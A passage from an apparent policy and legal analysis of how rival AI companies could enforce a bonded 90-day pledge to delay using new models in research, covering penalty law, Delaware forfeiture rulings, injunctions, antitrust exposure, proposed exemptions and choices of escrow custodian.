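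Paying the penalty to a charity discourages the companies from settling privately, but it makes the penalty harder to enforce. The charity loses nothing when a company breaks its pledge, so an American court might not see the payment as an estimate of anybody's loss.

### Whether mutual restraint is a legitimate interest

English law gives the companies more room, because an agreed sum can protect an interest that goes beyond compensation. B slowed down in exchange for A doing the same, so it wanted A's restraint more than a claim for lost customers. One breach could also destroy the pact, since C and D would stop waiting once they suspected that others were no longer doing so. Dunlop similarly feared that one cut-price sale would lead to more, and Cavendish needed to trust the men whose business it was buying. The terms would also look fair, because all four companies have good lawyers,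 each accepts the same sum, and none knows at signing whether it will pay or collect.

A's lawyers would reply that English judges in earlier cases could compare Makdessi's loss with the sale price, and the parking charge with what local authorities charged. There is no established price for using an AI model in research too early. A would also owe the full 12 if one of its engineers ran the model on training code for a single afternoon, and Lord Dunedin was suspicious of contracts that set a single sum for both serious and trifling breaches. A could also argue that its rivals' real interest was in holding back a competitor. A judge who agreed would not call that interest legitimate, and if competition law forbids the pact, the size of the sum won't matter.

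An English court would probably still enforce a sum of 12 for a deliberate breach lasting several weeks. It would start from a strong presumption that the companies knew what they were doing, and they could draft the contract to exclude a breach by one engineer lasting an afternoon. A sum several times larger would be much more likely to be unenforceable, because the companies could justify it only by the low chance of catching a cheat.

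In an American state that follows the Restatement, even the 12 would depend on evidence of loss. Delaware courts might be more lenient. The state's Supreme Court upheld a merger fee of about 2% of Bell Atlantic's market value, and 2% of an AI company worth $500 billion would be $10 billion. But that fee compensated for the loss of an entire merger, whereas A's head start would affect only part of B's business.

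### The windfall clause and its remedies

B, C and D would have to prove their actual losses if a court struck out the 12. The closest analysis of how that might go concerns a different promise, the windfall clause, under which an AI developer agrees to give away a share of its profits for the common good if they become extreme, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output. Bridge, a law student, examined how English courts would treat such a clause in a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum.

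Bridge starts with the ordinary rules on damages. An English court awards damages only for losses that both sides could have foreseen as "not unlikely" when they signed. If a loss depends on hypothetical events, the court estimates their chances but ignores any that are only "remote speculation". A developer could break its promise before the profits arrived, perhaps by selling the technology, and then argue that the profits were only speculation. Bridge fears that judges would agree, because a claim that one company is about to control 1% of the world economy may sound outlandish until it happens. The intended recipient of the money would also have to prove its case from technical records and messages that the developer holds and might hide.

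Breaking the promise would therefore often be cheaper than keeping it. A developer that keeps its word pays the agreed share for certain, while one that breaks it pays at most that share plus legal fees, and only if it loses in court. If the fees came to 5% of the amount due, breach would be cheaper unless the developer thought it had more than about a 95% chance of losing. Bridge acknowledges that this calculation leaves out bad publicity and the reaction of employees. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike calculated in a 2020 critique, later published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for that year.

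One of Bridge's proposed solutions is a term in which both sides agree that extreme profits are not a remote prospect, so that the developer can't argue otherwise later. But Bridge thinks a court would more likely than not treat it as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. The developer could owe billions for breaking a promise that would probably have brought the recipient nothing, and the recipient would have given little in return.

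The 90-day pledge does better on several of these points. Each company makes the others the same promise it receives. The agreed sum is fixed, which also limits how much A would spend on lawyers to avoid paying it. B has to prove only that A used the model, not that A was about to become extremely rich. Judges have also seen far more of AI since Bridge shelved the project in 2023, so they would probably more easily believe that a two-month lead is valuable.

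But these advantages depend heavily on the agreed sum. Without it, B has to show how much A's head start cost it, largely from A's own records. One of Bridge's loopholes would also work here. A developer could sell its technology to a company that had never signed the clause, and a court would not order the developer to break its contract with a good-faith buyer. Similarly, A could license its new model on day 30 to a developer outside the pact, let that developer build the successor, and buy the result. The pledge would have to cover such transfers as well as A's own research.

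Bridge dealt only with English law and recommended consulting an experienced commercial barrister. The analysis is more useful as a list of ways a promise can fail than as an estimate of what a court would do.

### Payment as a price or a condition

The companies could try to avoid the rule against penalties by leaving out any promise to wait. Their contract could let any member use a new model in its own research at any time, for a fee of 12 if it did so within 90 days. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2015) explains that the English rule covers only remedies for breach. A would not be in breach if it used a model early and paid the fee. Makdessi's challenge failed for the same reason, according to the barristers at Blackstone Chambers.

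A would object that the fee was a penalty under another name. Judges look at substance, and might well agree if the rest of the contract was about waiting and nobody expected a member to pay. The companies could respond by making early use a real choice, but that would weaken the pact. A member that paid would have kept to the agreement, so it would lose less of its reputation, and no court could order it to stop. In the worked example, if A's other losses fell from 2 to zero, the fee needed to deter it would rise from 10.7 to 13.3.

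With a condition, A receives money only if it has waited. The most likely objection is that a court may excuse a company's failure to meet the condition. In *Thompson Street v. Sonova*, the Delaware courts considered a buyer that would lose its right to compensation unless it gave notice of its claim by a set date. *Delaware reaffirms the limits of conditions precedent to an indemnification claim*, a note by the law firm Cadwalader, describes the state Supreme Court's framework for deciding when to excuse such a condition.

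American judges generally ask whether the condition was a material part of the bargain and whether enforcing it would cause a disproportionate loss. Waiting is the purpose of the AI companies' bargain, so a court would be unlikely to excuse a company that hadn't waited, though it might excuse one that had waited but filed its computer logs a day late.

### Forfeiting a benefit under Delaware law

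Delaware judges have been especially firm in enforcing conditions on deferred payments. In *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court enforced one against six partners who had left a financial firm and, according to the firm, begun competing with it within a year. Their partnership agreement spread part of what the firm owed them over four years and let it keep any instalments not yet due if they competed. The six lost between just under $100,000 and over $5 million each.

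The lower court had refused to enforce the forfeiture because it considered the term an unreasonable restraint of trade, but the Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that agreed damages are a remedy for breach, whereas these partners had failed to meet a condition for getting paid. They were also free to compete if they gave up the money. The court concluded that courts should hold sophisticated parties to a term like this without asking whether it is reasonable, except in cases of unconscionability, bad faith or other extraordinary circumstances.

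Later that year, *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (Seitz, 2024) extended the rule beyond partnerships and to benefits that a company had already paid. LKQ wanted a former plant manager on a salary of $109,000 to return the proceeds of shares it had awarded him over eight years. Seitz left open whether a court should review a forfeiture so extreme that an unsophisticated person had no real choice, but an AI company could hardly claim to be unsophisticated.

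The rule does not protect a promise not to compete. Fortiline could not get a court order enforcing such promises against former employees because the promises were too broad, so it asked for damages instead. Zurn (2025), in *Fortiline, Inc. v. McCall*, ruled that the change of remedy made no difference. A promise not to compete must be reasonable whatever remedy the company seeks, whereas a forfeiture only takes away a predetermined benefit and does not forbid competing. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in February 2026. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2026) advises companies that buy a business to offer the sellers a separate benefit, on top of the purchase price, that the sellers lose if they compete.

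In another ruling that month, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a company can take back an employee's shares automatically and still enforce the other promises in the same agreement (Micheletti, Parker and West, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Automatic Forfeiture Provision Does Not Invalidate Contract*). In the AI case, A would probably still have to keep its remaining promises after losing its money, such as opening its logs.

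The four companies could copy this structure by forming a Delaware partnership that pays a member each time it completes a wait. Like Cantor Fitzgerald, they could also include a separate promise to wait, so that a court might still enforce the forfeiture even if it struck down the promise.

A would probably object that the benefit was its own money. If each member pays in 12 and gets it back for waiting, the arrangement looks much like a deposit, which a court might test as a penalty. The Cantor Fitzgerald case gives some support for enforcement, because the partners' accounts contained units they had bought as well as their share of the profits. Outside money, perhaps from a government or a group of large customers, would be safer, but someone would have to be willing to provide it.

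A partner choosing a new job is very different from rivals rewarding one another for holding back. Delaware courts' respect for freedom of contract cannot override federal competition law.

### Foreign law, arbitration and expert panels

The companies could choose a governing law that allows penalties, such as German law, which normally holds merchants to the penalties they promise. But most leading AI companies and much of their property are in the United States, and a company resisting a penalty would try to bring the dispute there. An American court may refuse to apply a foreign law that has no real connection with the parties, or that conflicts with a basic policy of the state with the strongest interest in the dispute.

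Arbitration reduces the risk that a court will refuse to enforce the penalty. If the companies take their dispute to private arbitrators, the New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in most countries to enforce the award without reconsidering the merits. In *Pencil Hill v US Città di Palermo* (2016), the English High Court enforced an award against an Italian football club that included a penalty valid under Swiss law. The judge gave more weight to the policy of upholding international awards than to the policy against penalties.

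A would most likely object that the award offends public policy, one of the few grounds on which the Convention lets a court refuse enforcement. An American court might be less willing to enforce the award than the English one, especially if it thought the award enforced an illegal agreement between competitors. Arbitration also achieves little if English or New York law governs the contract, because the arbitrators should then apply the rule against penalties themselves.

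Bridge suggests letting a panel of experts in AI, economics and law decide the size of the loss after a breach. English courts rarely set aside such decisions, and because the contract would fix no sum in advance, a judge would have little to treat as a penalty. Bridge expects the developer to push for experts who are sceptical about AI, and expects the result to depend heavily on who sits on the panel. A developer that knows more than the experts about its own progress might also break its pledge when it thinks they will underestimate the damage.

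A more basic objection for the four companies is that even a perfect panel would award only what B, C and D had lost. That might be 6, but deterring A takes 10.7.

### A sum for each day of breach

The companies could charge by the day, as some building contracts do for late work. Spreading 10.7 over the 60 days of A's breach gives about 0.18 a day. The engineer's one-afternoon breach would then cost A very little, so A could no longer complain that the contract treated trivial and serious breaches alike.

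A daily penalty may be too small to deter A if A gets much of its gain early. Suppose A gains 5 in the first ten days and another 5 over the following fifty. If it plans to stop after ten days, its net gain is 3 after other losses of 2, and deterring it takes a stake of 4. A penalty of 0.18 a day would cost it only 1.8 over those ten days.

The companies could instead charge 4 for any deliberate breach of up to ten days, plus about 0.13 for each further day, for a total of 10.7 on the sixtieth day. A would probably argue that the first payment is a penalty when the breach is short, so the companies would need evidence of how quickly a strong model speeds up research. They would also need A's logs to count the days. The contract could presume that the breach began on the last day for which A has complete records.

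### An order to stop

On day 41, the day after the evaluator discovers the breach, B could ask a judge for an injunction ordering A to take its model off the successor project. The injunction would cut short A's gain, and the rule against penalties would not apply because B would not be asking for money. If A disobeyed, the judge could fine it for contempt of court and in serious cases send its executives to prison.

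Judges usually grant an injunction only if money would be an inadequate remedy. B has a good case because its losses are hard to measure and because courts enforce a promise not to do something more readily than a promise to do something. A could cite the agreed 12 as proof that money was enough, so the contract should say that the sum does not replace an injunction.

The companies could also agree in advance that a breach would cause irreparable harm, but this wouldn't make an invalid promise enforceable. Fortiline's agreements contained a similar term, and Zurn held that it had no effect on whether the promises were reasonable. Bridge doubts that an English court would follow a term requiring it to order performance, but would include one anyway because it might influence an undecided judge or discourage a breach.

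Ordinary lawsuits are far too slow for a 90-day promise. The Cantor Fitzgerald partners left in 2010 and 2011, and the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on their forfeitures in January 2024. The delay did the firm little harm because it had kept the money. A manager at LKQ had agreed to stay away from competitors for nine months, but the same court ruled on his case more than three and a half years after he left.

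Emergency orders can come much faster. In *Araci v Fallon* (2011), the English Court of Appeal stopped a jockey, on the day of the Derby, from riding a rival horse in breach of his written promise. Bridge expects an injunction to come too late to stop a developer from selling its technology, because a sale can take an instant. But A's breach lasts for weeks, and an order on day 45 would still prevent 45 of the 60 days of early use.

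A judge can't undo what A has already gained, though. If A got half the benefit in the first ten days, an order on day 45 would come too late to prevent that. The judge could order A to delete the code its model had written, but the engineers would remember what they had learned from it.

B also takes a risk by applying, because courts usually make the applicant promise, or post security, to compensate the other side if an emergency order turns out to be wrong. A false alarm that stopped A's research for 60 days could leave B owing billions, so B might hesitate if its only evidence was a few suspicious log entries. The contract could make B, C and D share that liability and let them apply only after the adjudicator had made a provisional finding against A.

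## Competition law and bonded agreements among rivals

An emergency order or a claim for the agreed 12 is available only if the four companies' agreement was legal. They are competitors who have promised to hold back, and section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits every contract "in restraint of trade". Courts read this as a ban only on unreasonable restraints and have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

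### Outright condemnation and weighing

Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing and output restrictions, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without considering any justification. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, the companies can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits. Defendants usually win under the rule of reason, though a case can take years.

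*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a coordinated pause raises the problem most sharply. Felstead counts limits on a product's development as output restrictions, so the 90-day wait would be one even though A can sell its new model throughout. The companies could reply that judges condemn outright only the kinds of agreement they know well, and that no court has seen one like this. A judge might well accept that argument.

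The companies would then have to show that the wait helps competition, and safety alone may not count. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act assumes that competition serves the public best. AI companies would therefore do badly if they argued that racing is too dangerous. They would do better to argue that the wait improves the product, for example because business customers will pay more for a model they can trust.

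Felstead thinks that a judge might be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who have no contract with the companies. Others oppose such leniency. One respondent to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that weighing lost competition against other kinds of benefit is beyond the agencies' expertise and would invite every industry to argue that its own cause deserves an exception.

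### A stake is evidence of an agreement

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so four companies that each decide independently to wait 90 days do not break it. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective (commitment, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection) also prove the existence and terms of an agreement. A stake is the most conspicuous of those consequences. A plaintiff could show the court a contract, four deposits of 12, and perhaps an adjudicator's written finding that A had failed to hold back as promised.

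The legal risk also makes the pact less attractive to join. In the worked example, an honest member gains a benefit of 2, but a stake of 12 costs it 1.2 in false alarms and tied-up money, leaving 0.8. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case recover three times their losses, and each defendant can be liable for the whole amount. If a member stood to lose 20 in such a case, a 4% chance of losing would cancel the remaining 0.8. Felstead adds that state attorneys general can sue regardless of what the federal authorities decide.

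The rule against penalties makes this worse. To defend the 12 as a reasonable sum, B's economists would estimate how many customers B would lose if A got ahead. In an antitrust case, the same estimate would be evidence that the pact exists to protect market shares. Paying forfeited money to a charity avoids this problem but makes the sum harder to enforce.

If the pact is illegal, the stake is probably worthless too. *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982) concerned a steel company that had promised to pay into a miners' union's benefit funds whenever it bought coal from producers without a union contract. The Supreme Court held that a court could not order the company to pay if the promise violated antitrust law. A would use the same defence against a claim for agreed damages. With escrow, A has already handed over the money, and courts often refuse to help either side of an illegal bargain, which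 favours whoever holds the money. But a custodian facing conflicting demands would probably ask a judge who should get the money, and the judge would be reluctant to order payment under an illegal pact.

The custodian could also face liability under competition law. In 2015 the European Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels in products it did not sell. A bank that only holds money for an openly published agreement is in a much better position, but its lawyers would ask about the case.

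### The subscribers' lawsuit

The companies already face an antitrust claim, although they have made no contract and put up no stake. On 18 September 2026 four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in federal court in the Northern District of California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs want to represent all paid subscribers in the United States.

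The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed, largely on 12 September, to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduced the value of the subscriptions. Their main evidence is Amodei's essay and the public replies from the other companies' leaders the same day. They also allege that the coordination began months earlier, according to *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026), published on a conservative legal blog. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

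The companies did not immediately comment, and no formal reply or ruling is known as of early December 2026. The claim that an agreement existed looks weak because the replies named no date, measure of pace or penalty. However, Altman wrote that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs could read this as an offer to act together, but he may have meant only that OpenAI would act by itself. Even if the plaintiffs prove an agreement, they will have to estimate how much better their chatbots would have been without it. A bonded pact would spare future plaintiffs from having to prove an agreement, but they would still have to prove their losses.

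### The steel cartel's common fund

Rivals have run bonded agreements before. In September 1926 the steelmakers of Germany, France, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar formed the International Steel Cartel and gave each national group a quota. Each group paid $1 into a common fund for every ton it made, and $4 for every ton above its quota. A group that fell short of its quota received $2 for each missing ton.

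German producers regularly exceeded their quota when demand at home was strong, and they paid most of the fines. The fine was smaller than the gain from a breach, so it worked as a fee, and they evidently preferred paying it to cutting production. But they resented paying the most, which gave them a reason to renegotiate, and they won concessions on the fines. The production quotas collapsed in the Depression, around 1930 and 1931, and a new cartel formed in 1933 limited exports instead.

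The steel cartel could check compliance more easily than AI companies could, because tons of steel are easy to count. AI companies would also care more about a single large breach than about a steady excess over the agreed limit.

Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow concluded in their survey *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) that cheating sometimes ends cartels, but that newcomers and changing market conditions are bigger threats. In a 2011 statistical study, they found that modern international cartels were less likely to collapse if they had a plan for compensating members when demand shifted, and more likely to collapse if they retaliated against suspected cheats. The link with retaliation may be partly because cartels already in trouble do most of the retaliating. Even so, the study favours sums that members fix in advance over punishments they improvise, and the survey suggests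 that a developer outside the pact may be a greater danger than a cheat inside it.

In 1926 cartels were legal in much of Europe. Germany's highest civil court had even ruled in 1897 that an association of wood-pulp makers could enforce penalties against a member for selling outside the association. Today Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment", and makes them automatically void.

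The European Court of Justice applied an earlier version of that article in 2008 to a scheme that resembles the steel fund. Ireland's ten main beef processors had planned to cut their industry's capacity by about a quarter. Companies that stayed in business would compensate those that closed by paying €2 for each animal up to their usual volume and €11 for each additional animal. The court held that the scheme's object was to restrict competition, even if the processors meant to rescue an industry in crisis, and it treated the higher payment as a deterrent to growth.

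Agreements about technology can break the same rule. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The AI companies would be in a better position in one respect, because they would be holding back a technology that may endanger the public, whereas the carmakers held back one that protects it. European law would also allow the four companies' restriction if they could prove that it brings technical or economic progress, shares the benefit fairly with consumers, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition.

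### Separate contracts with one auditor

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that rival AI developers could join without contracting with one another. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models, and all of them resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. In one version, developers decide for themselves whether to pause, under public pressure. In another, they sign a joint agreement. In a third, each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses.

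The auditor's version could easily include a stake. Each company would pay a deposit under its own contract, and any forfeited deposit would go to a charity, so no company would owe its rivals money or have a right to sue them. Felstead considers this version more defensible than a joint agreement but warns that it still works like a coordinated restraint, because one company's failed test holds back another's product.

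American courts also look past separate contracts when a middleman uses them to organise rivals. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had orchestrated a conspiracy among five publishers to raise e-book prices, although each publisher had its own contract with Apple. Four AI companies that signed identical contracts in the same week, each knowing that the others would sign, could face a similar argument.

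The safest contract would require A to pause only when A's own model fails a test. That looks like ordinary quality control and doesn't depend on what B does. But it defeats the main purpose of a conditional pledge, because A would have to pause even if B carried on.

### A bond posted alone

A company could also post a bond by itself. Company A might deposit 12 with a custodian and promise a charity that it will forfeit the money if it uses a new model in research within 90 days. Section 1 does not apply because there is no agreement between rivals. Such a bond suits a company that plans to wait anyway and wants people to believe it, as Anthropic might with its 14-day wait. It is unattractive to other companies because they would be slowing down alone and putting up money to do so.

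If A makes its bond conditional on B, C and D doing the same, it regains its protection but also takes on much of the legal risk again. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. On a public call with stock analysts, its chief executive had described the terms on which Valassis would end a price war with its only rival. The rival never accepted, but the FTC treated the call as an invitation to collude. A's public announcement of a conditional bond could look like such an invitation, and matching bonds from its rivals a week later could look like acceptance.

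In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees little legal risk in a promise merely to stop competing. The promise to assist is different because the other project would presumably have to consent, and OpenAI expects to make "case-by-case agreements". A company could avoid some of the legal risk by tying its bond to something other than its rivals' promises, such as an evaluator's judgement that research with a model is safe.

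### The suspicion that safety is an excuse

The case against special treatment for AI companies is strong. A company in the lead gains from a freeze, which preserves its position and saves it the cost of the next training run. It can usually find a safety reason for a freeze, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether that reason is sincere. One of the Chamber's respondents cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, Washington Monthly, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

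American officials have said much the same. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that in September 2026 FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree limits among themselves. A month later the Trump administration described the companies' bid for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The President's signature on the White House Accord does not help the companies either, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by saying that federal officials had known about it and gone along with it.

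Putting money at stake does little to dispel suspicion of collusion, because cartels do it too. Other terms of the pact would be better evidence of good faith because they would be of little use to a cartel. The companies could publish the whole contract, let any developer join, have a test result rather than a date trigger each wait, and send forfeited money to a charity. They could also leave one another free to set prices and release products.

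### Guidance and review letters

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on which collaborations among competitors were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner but not yet chair, dissented. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents have asked for protection for joint safety work. Felstead wants the new guidelines to explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason.

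Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a particular plan, and it answers in a business review letter. The four companies could submit the full contract, including the stake, and sign only if the answer was favourable. Most of the Chamber's respondents preferred guidance or such letters to an exemption. One wished for more confidence in today's agencies, and another hoped for "prompt (!)" replies.

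Neither guidelines nor a letter would stop a private lawsuit like the subscribers'. They would mainly remove the fear of federal enforcement, though a favourable letter might also influence a judge. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably right for sharing test methods or incident reports, but a promise to slow down with a penalty attached is much harder to fit into those routes.

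The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal law written to encourage joint research, has courts judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason and limits plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of triple damages. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a bonded agreement among rivals to do so. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, for a limited time and subject to review.

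### An exemption from Congress

Some members of Congress have gone further and proposed antitrust exemptions. Representative Bob Latta offered one in June 2026 as an amendment to a House bill, and Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced their own version in July. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Google supports the Schiff and Banks bill, but in the announcement by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) it praises sharing threat intelligence and working on standards, not slowing AI development.

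The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) and the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which contains Latta's text, share most of their wording but differ on points that matter for a bonded pledge.

| | Senate bill | House amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct protected when companies slow down | Coordinating or entering into agreements to delay or limit AI development or release | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for doing so |
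| Advance written notice | To the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division | To the Attorney General and the FTC |
| When self-improving AI counts as a covered risk | If it creates a "substantial" risk of certain serious harms | If it creates a "reasonable" risk of them |
| When the government can still seek a court order | If the companies cannot prove good faith and an exclusive safety purpose, or if the slowdown would probably increase the covered risks overall | If the Attorney General or FTC finds bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts |

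The Senate wording is much better for a stake because it covers agreements. The House wording might protect the meetings where the companies planned a delay but leave the contract itself open to antitrust challenge. The 90-day promise fits either list of risks, since using a strong model to build its successor is close to self-improving AI as both texts describe it.

Both versions require the companies to prove that they acted in good faith and that any purpose other than safety was insubstantial. This would be hard to prove for a contract that pays 12 to A's competitors, because B would have to argue in one case that the money compensates it for lost customers and in another that protecting its customers was hardly a purpose of the pact. Paying a charity instead would again be safer under antitrust law but riskier under the rule against penalties, which neither text changes.

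A court could also interrupt a pact that met every condition. Under the Senate bill, the Attorney General could try to show that an American slowdown would increase the danger from AI developed in China. The companies' contract should therefore return deposits to their owners if a court ends the wait. Otherwise, the companies might argue for months over who had broken a promise that no longer applied. The notice to the Justice Department would be secret under either version, so critics could not examine the terms unless the companies published them. An American exemption would not protect the companies from European competition law.

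### A legal duty to slow down

Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross set thresholds, because obeying a law is not an antitrust conspiracy. Congress could also require a bond, as it does from coal companies. A judge would then enforce a statutory duty, so the companies would not need to defend the bond amount as an estimate of one another's losses.

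Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe one such proposal in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a draft called the SAFE AI Act that two Democrats and a Republican in the House proposed in early December. It would let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models may gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, enough time for a company to complete six 90-day waits.

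## Who holds the money and who decides that a pledge was broken

The four companies would have to choose a custodian to hold their deposits of 12 and an adjudicator to decide whether A cheated, until a law gives these jobs to an agency such as CAISI. They would also need a fact-finder to examine A's computers and report what happened on them.

### Why one body should not do all three jobs

Having a single organisation hold the money, investigate and decide whether a pledge was broken would be cheaper and faster. But the pledging company would then need to bribe, sue or hack only one organisation, and nobody would check that organisation's mistakes. An investigator who has spent weeks building a case against the company is also a poor judge of how strong the case is.

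Suppose an investigator catches 90% of real breaches and wrongly accuses 10% of honest members. If its findings are final, the smallest stake that deters A in the worked example is 10, and an honest member expects to lose 1 to false alarms. If an independent adjudicator then upholds 90% of the correct accusations and 20% of the mistaken ones, the stake needed rises only to about 10.1, while an honest member's expected loss falls to 0.2. The improvement disappears if the adjudicator simply accepts whatever the investigator finds.

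In the escrow example, the adjudicator has 21 days to decide, which leaves no time to recruit one after an accusation. Large construction projects often avoid this problem with a dispute board, a few experts whom both sides appoint when work starts. The four companies could appoint a similar panel, perhaps a retired judge and two engineers, before any of them knows which company will be accused.

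### Choosing a custodian

A custodian has to stay solvent, have no reason to favour the company that made the pledge, and pay when the adjudicator tells it to, even if that company or a government objects. No candidate meets all three requirements well.

| Custodian | Risk of losing the money | Independence from the companies | Power of courts over it | Resistance to government pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
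| Commercial bank | Very low if it holds government securities in a separate account | Weaker if it lends to them | Strong wherever it does business | Moderate, since it needs a licence |
| Central bank or international body | Almost none | Strong | Often limited by legal immunity | Strong against foreign governments, weak against its own |
| Government agency | Almost none | Mixed, since it may regulate them or buy from them | Mostly its own country's courts | Weak |
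| Nonprofit | Depends on the bank it uses | Weak if AI money funds it | Strong, and it may not be able to afford a long lawsuit | Weak to moderate |
| Smart contract | No insolvency, but bugs and theft | Strong | Weak unless somebody can change the program | Strong |

A commercial bank is the natural choice to hold the money because banks run escrows every day. An ordinary deposit is in effect a loan to the bank, so the companies should have the bank buy government securities with the money and keep them in a custody account that the bank's own creditors cannot claim. They should also avoid a bank that has lent one of them billions to build data centres.

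A bank that is willing to pay out the money it holds still has to obey the courts. In 2014 Argentina sent Bank of New York Mellon about $539 million to pay some of its bondholders. A judge in New York had ruled that Argentina could not pay them without also paying creditors who had rejected its earlier debt settlements, so the bank kept the money and Argentina defaulted. An American judge hearing a competition case could freeze the money the companies put up in much the same way.

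A central bank is a financially safer place to hold the money, but it rarely takes private customers and cannot ignore its own government's foreign policy. In a dispute that began around 2019, the Bank of England did not release gold worth more than $1 billion to Nicolás Maduro's Venezuelan government, which Britain had stopped recognising. An international body such as the Bank for International Settlements, which mainly serves central banks, would probably want governments to sign the agreement too.

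A government agency can hold cash collateral, as state coal regulators do, but Wyoming's handling of Alpha shows that an agency with other goals may hesitate to use its powers. Nonprofits have held much smaller stakes. Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation, collects both sides' money for a bet on a prediction and later pays it to the winner's chosen charity. Warren Buffett used it for his ten-year bet that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds. That bet was settled by comparing published returns, but few nonprofits would want to hold billions while A's lawyers disputed the facts.

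For a private agreement, it seems best to have the money held by a bank in a country where none of the four companies has much influence. The bank would act only on the panel's written instructions.

### Stakes that software takes automatically

Software already takes away participants' deposits without a custodian or judge on proof-of-stake blockchains, which are shared ledgers secured by those deposits. On Ethereum, the largest, computers called validators take turns adding blocks of transactions and vote on one another's blocks. Running a validator requires a deposit of at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency.

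A validator that signs two different blocks for the same turn, or casts certain contradictory votes, could help somebody rewrite the ledger. Every message carries a digital signature, so anyone who finds two conflicting messages can submit them as proof. The software checks the signatures, takes part of the validator's deposit and expels it, a process called slashing. A lone offender loses a small part, but the penalty rises with the number of validators slashed at about the same time and can reach the whole deposit.

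Slashing works because the signed messages are themselves the breach, so no one has to investigate what happened or interpret a contract. But operators have lost money by accidentally running the same validator on two machines, because the software cannot distinguish a mistake from an attack.

A's breach would leave no such proof. Chips could perhaps sign a record of the programs they ran, but A could use other chips or disguise the job. A smart contract could therefore only hold the money and release it according to an adjudicator's ruling. Bribing the custodian would then be hard, but the contract would bring its own risks. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, and drained about $50 million. Most of the network's users then agreed to alter the ledger so that investors could recover their money. Both the theft and the rescue suggest that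 a smart contract can't guarantee a forfeiture that nobody can interfere with.

### The Iran–United States Security Account

The best precedent for a large escrow between parties that distrusted each other is the Algerian-brokered deal under which Iran released 52 American detainees in January 1981. For the first of the deal's two escrows, the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into accounts that Iran had approved. An award by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986) describes how the Bank of England held gold, securities and cash in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once the Algerians confirmed that the detainees had left Iran, the Bank of England followed their instructions. It did not have to investigate anything, and the event that triggered payment was public.

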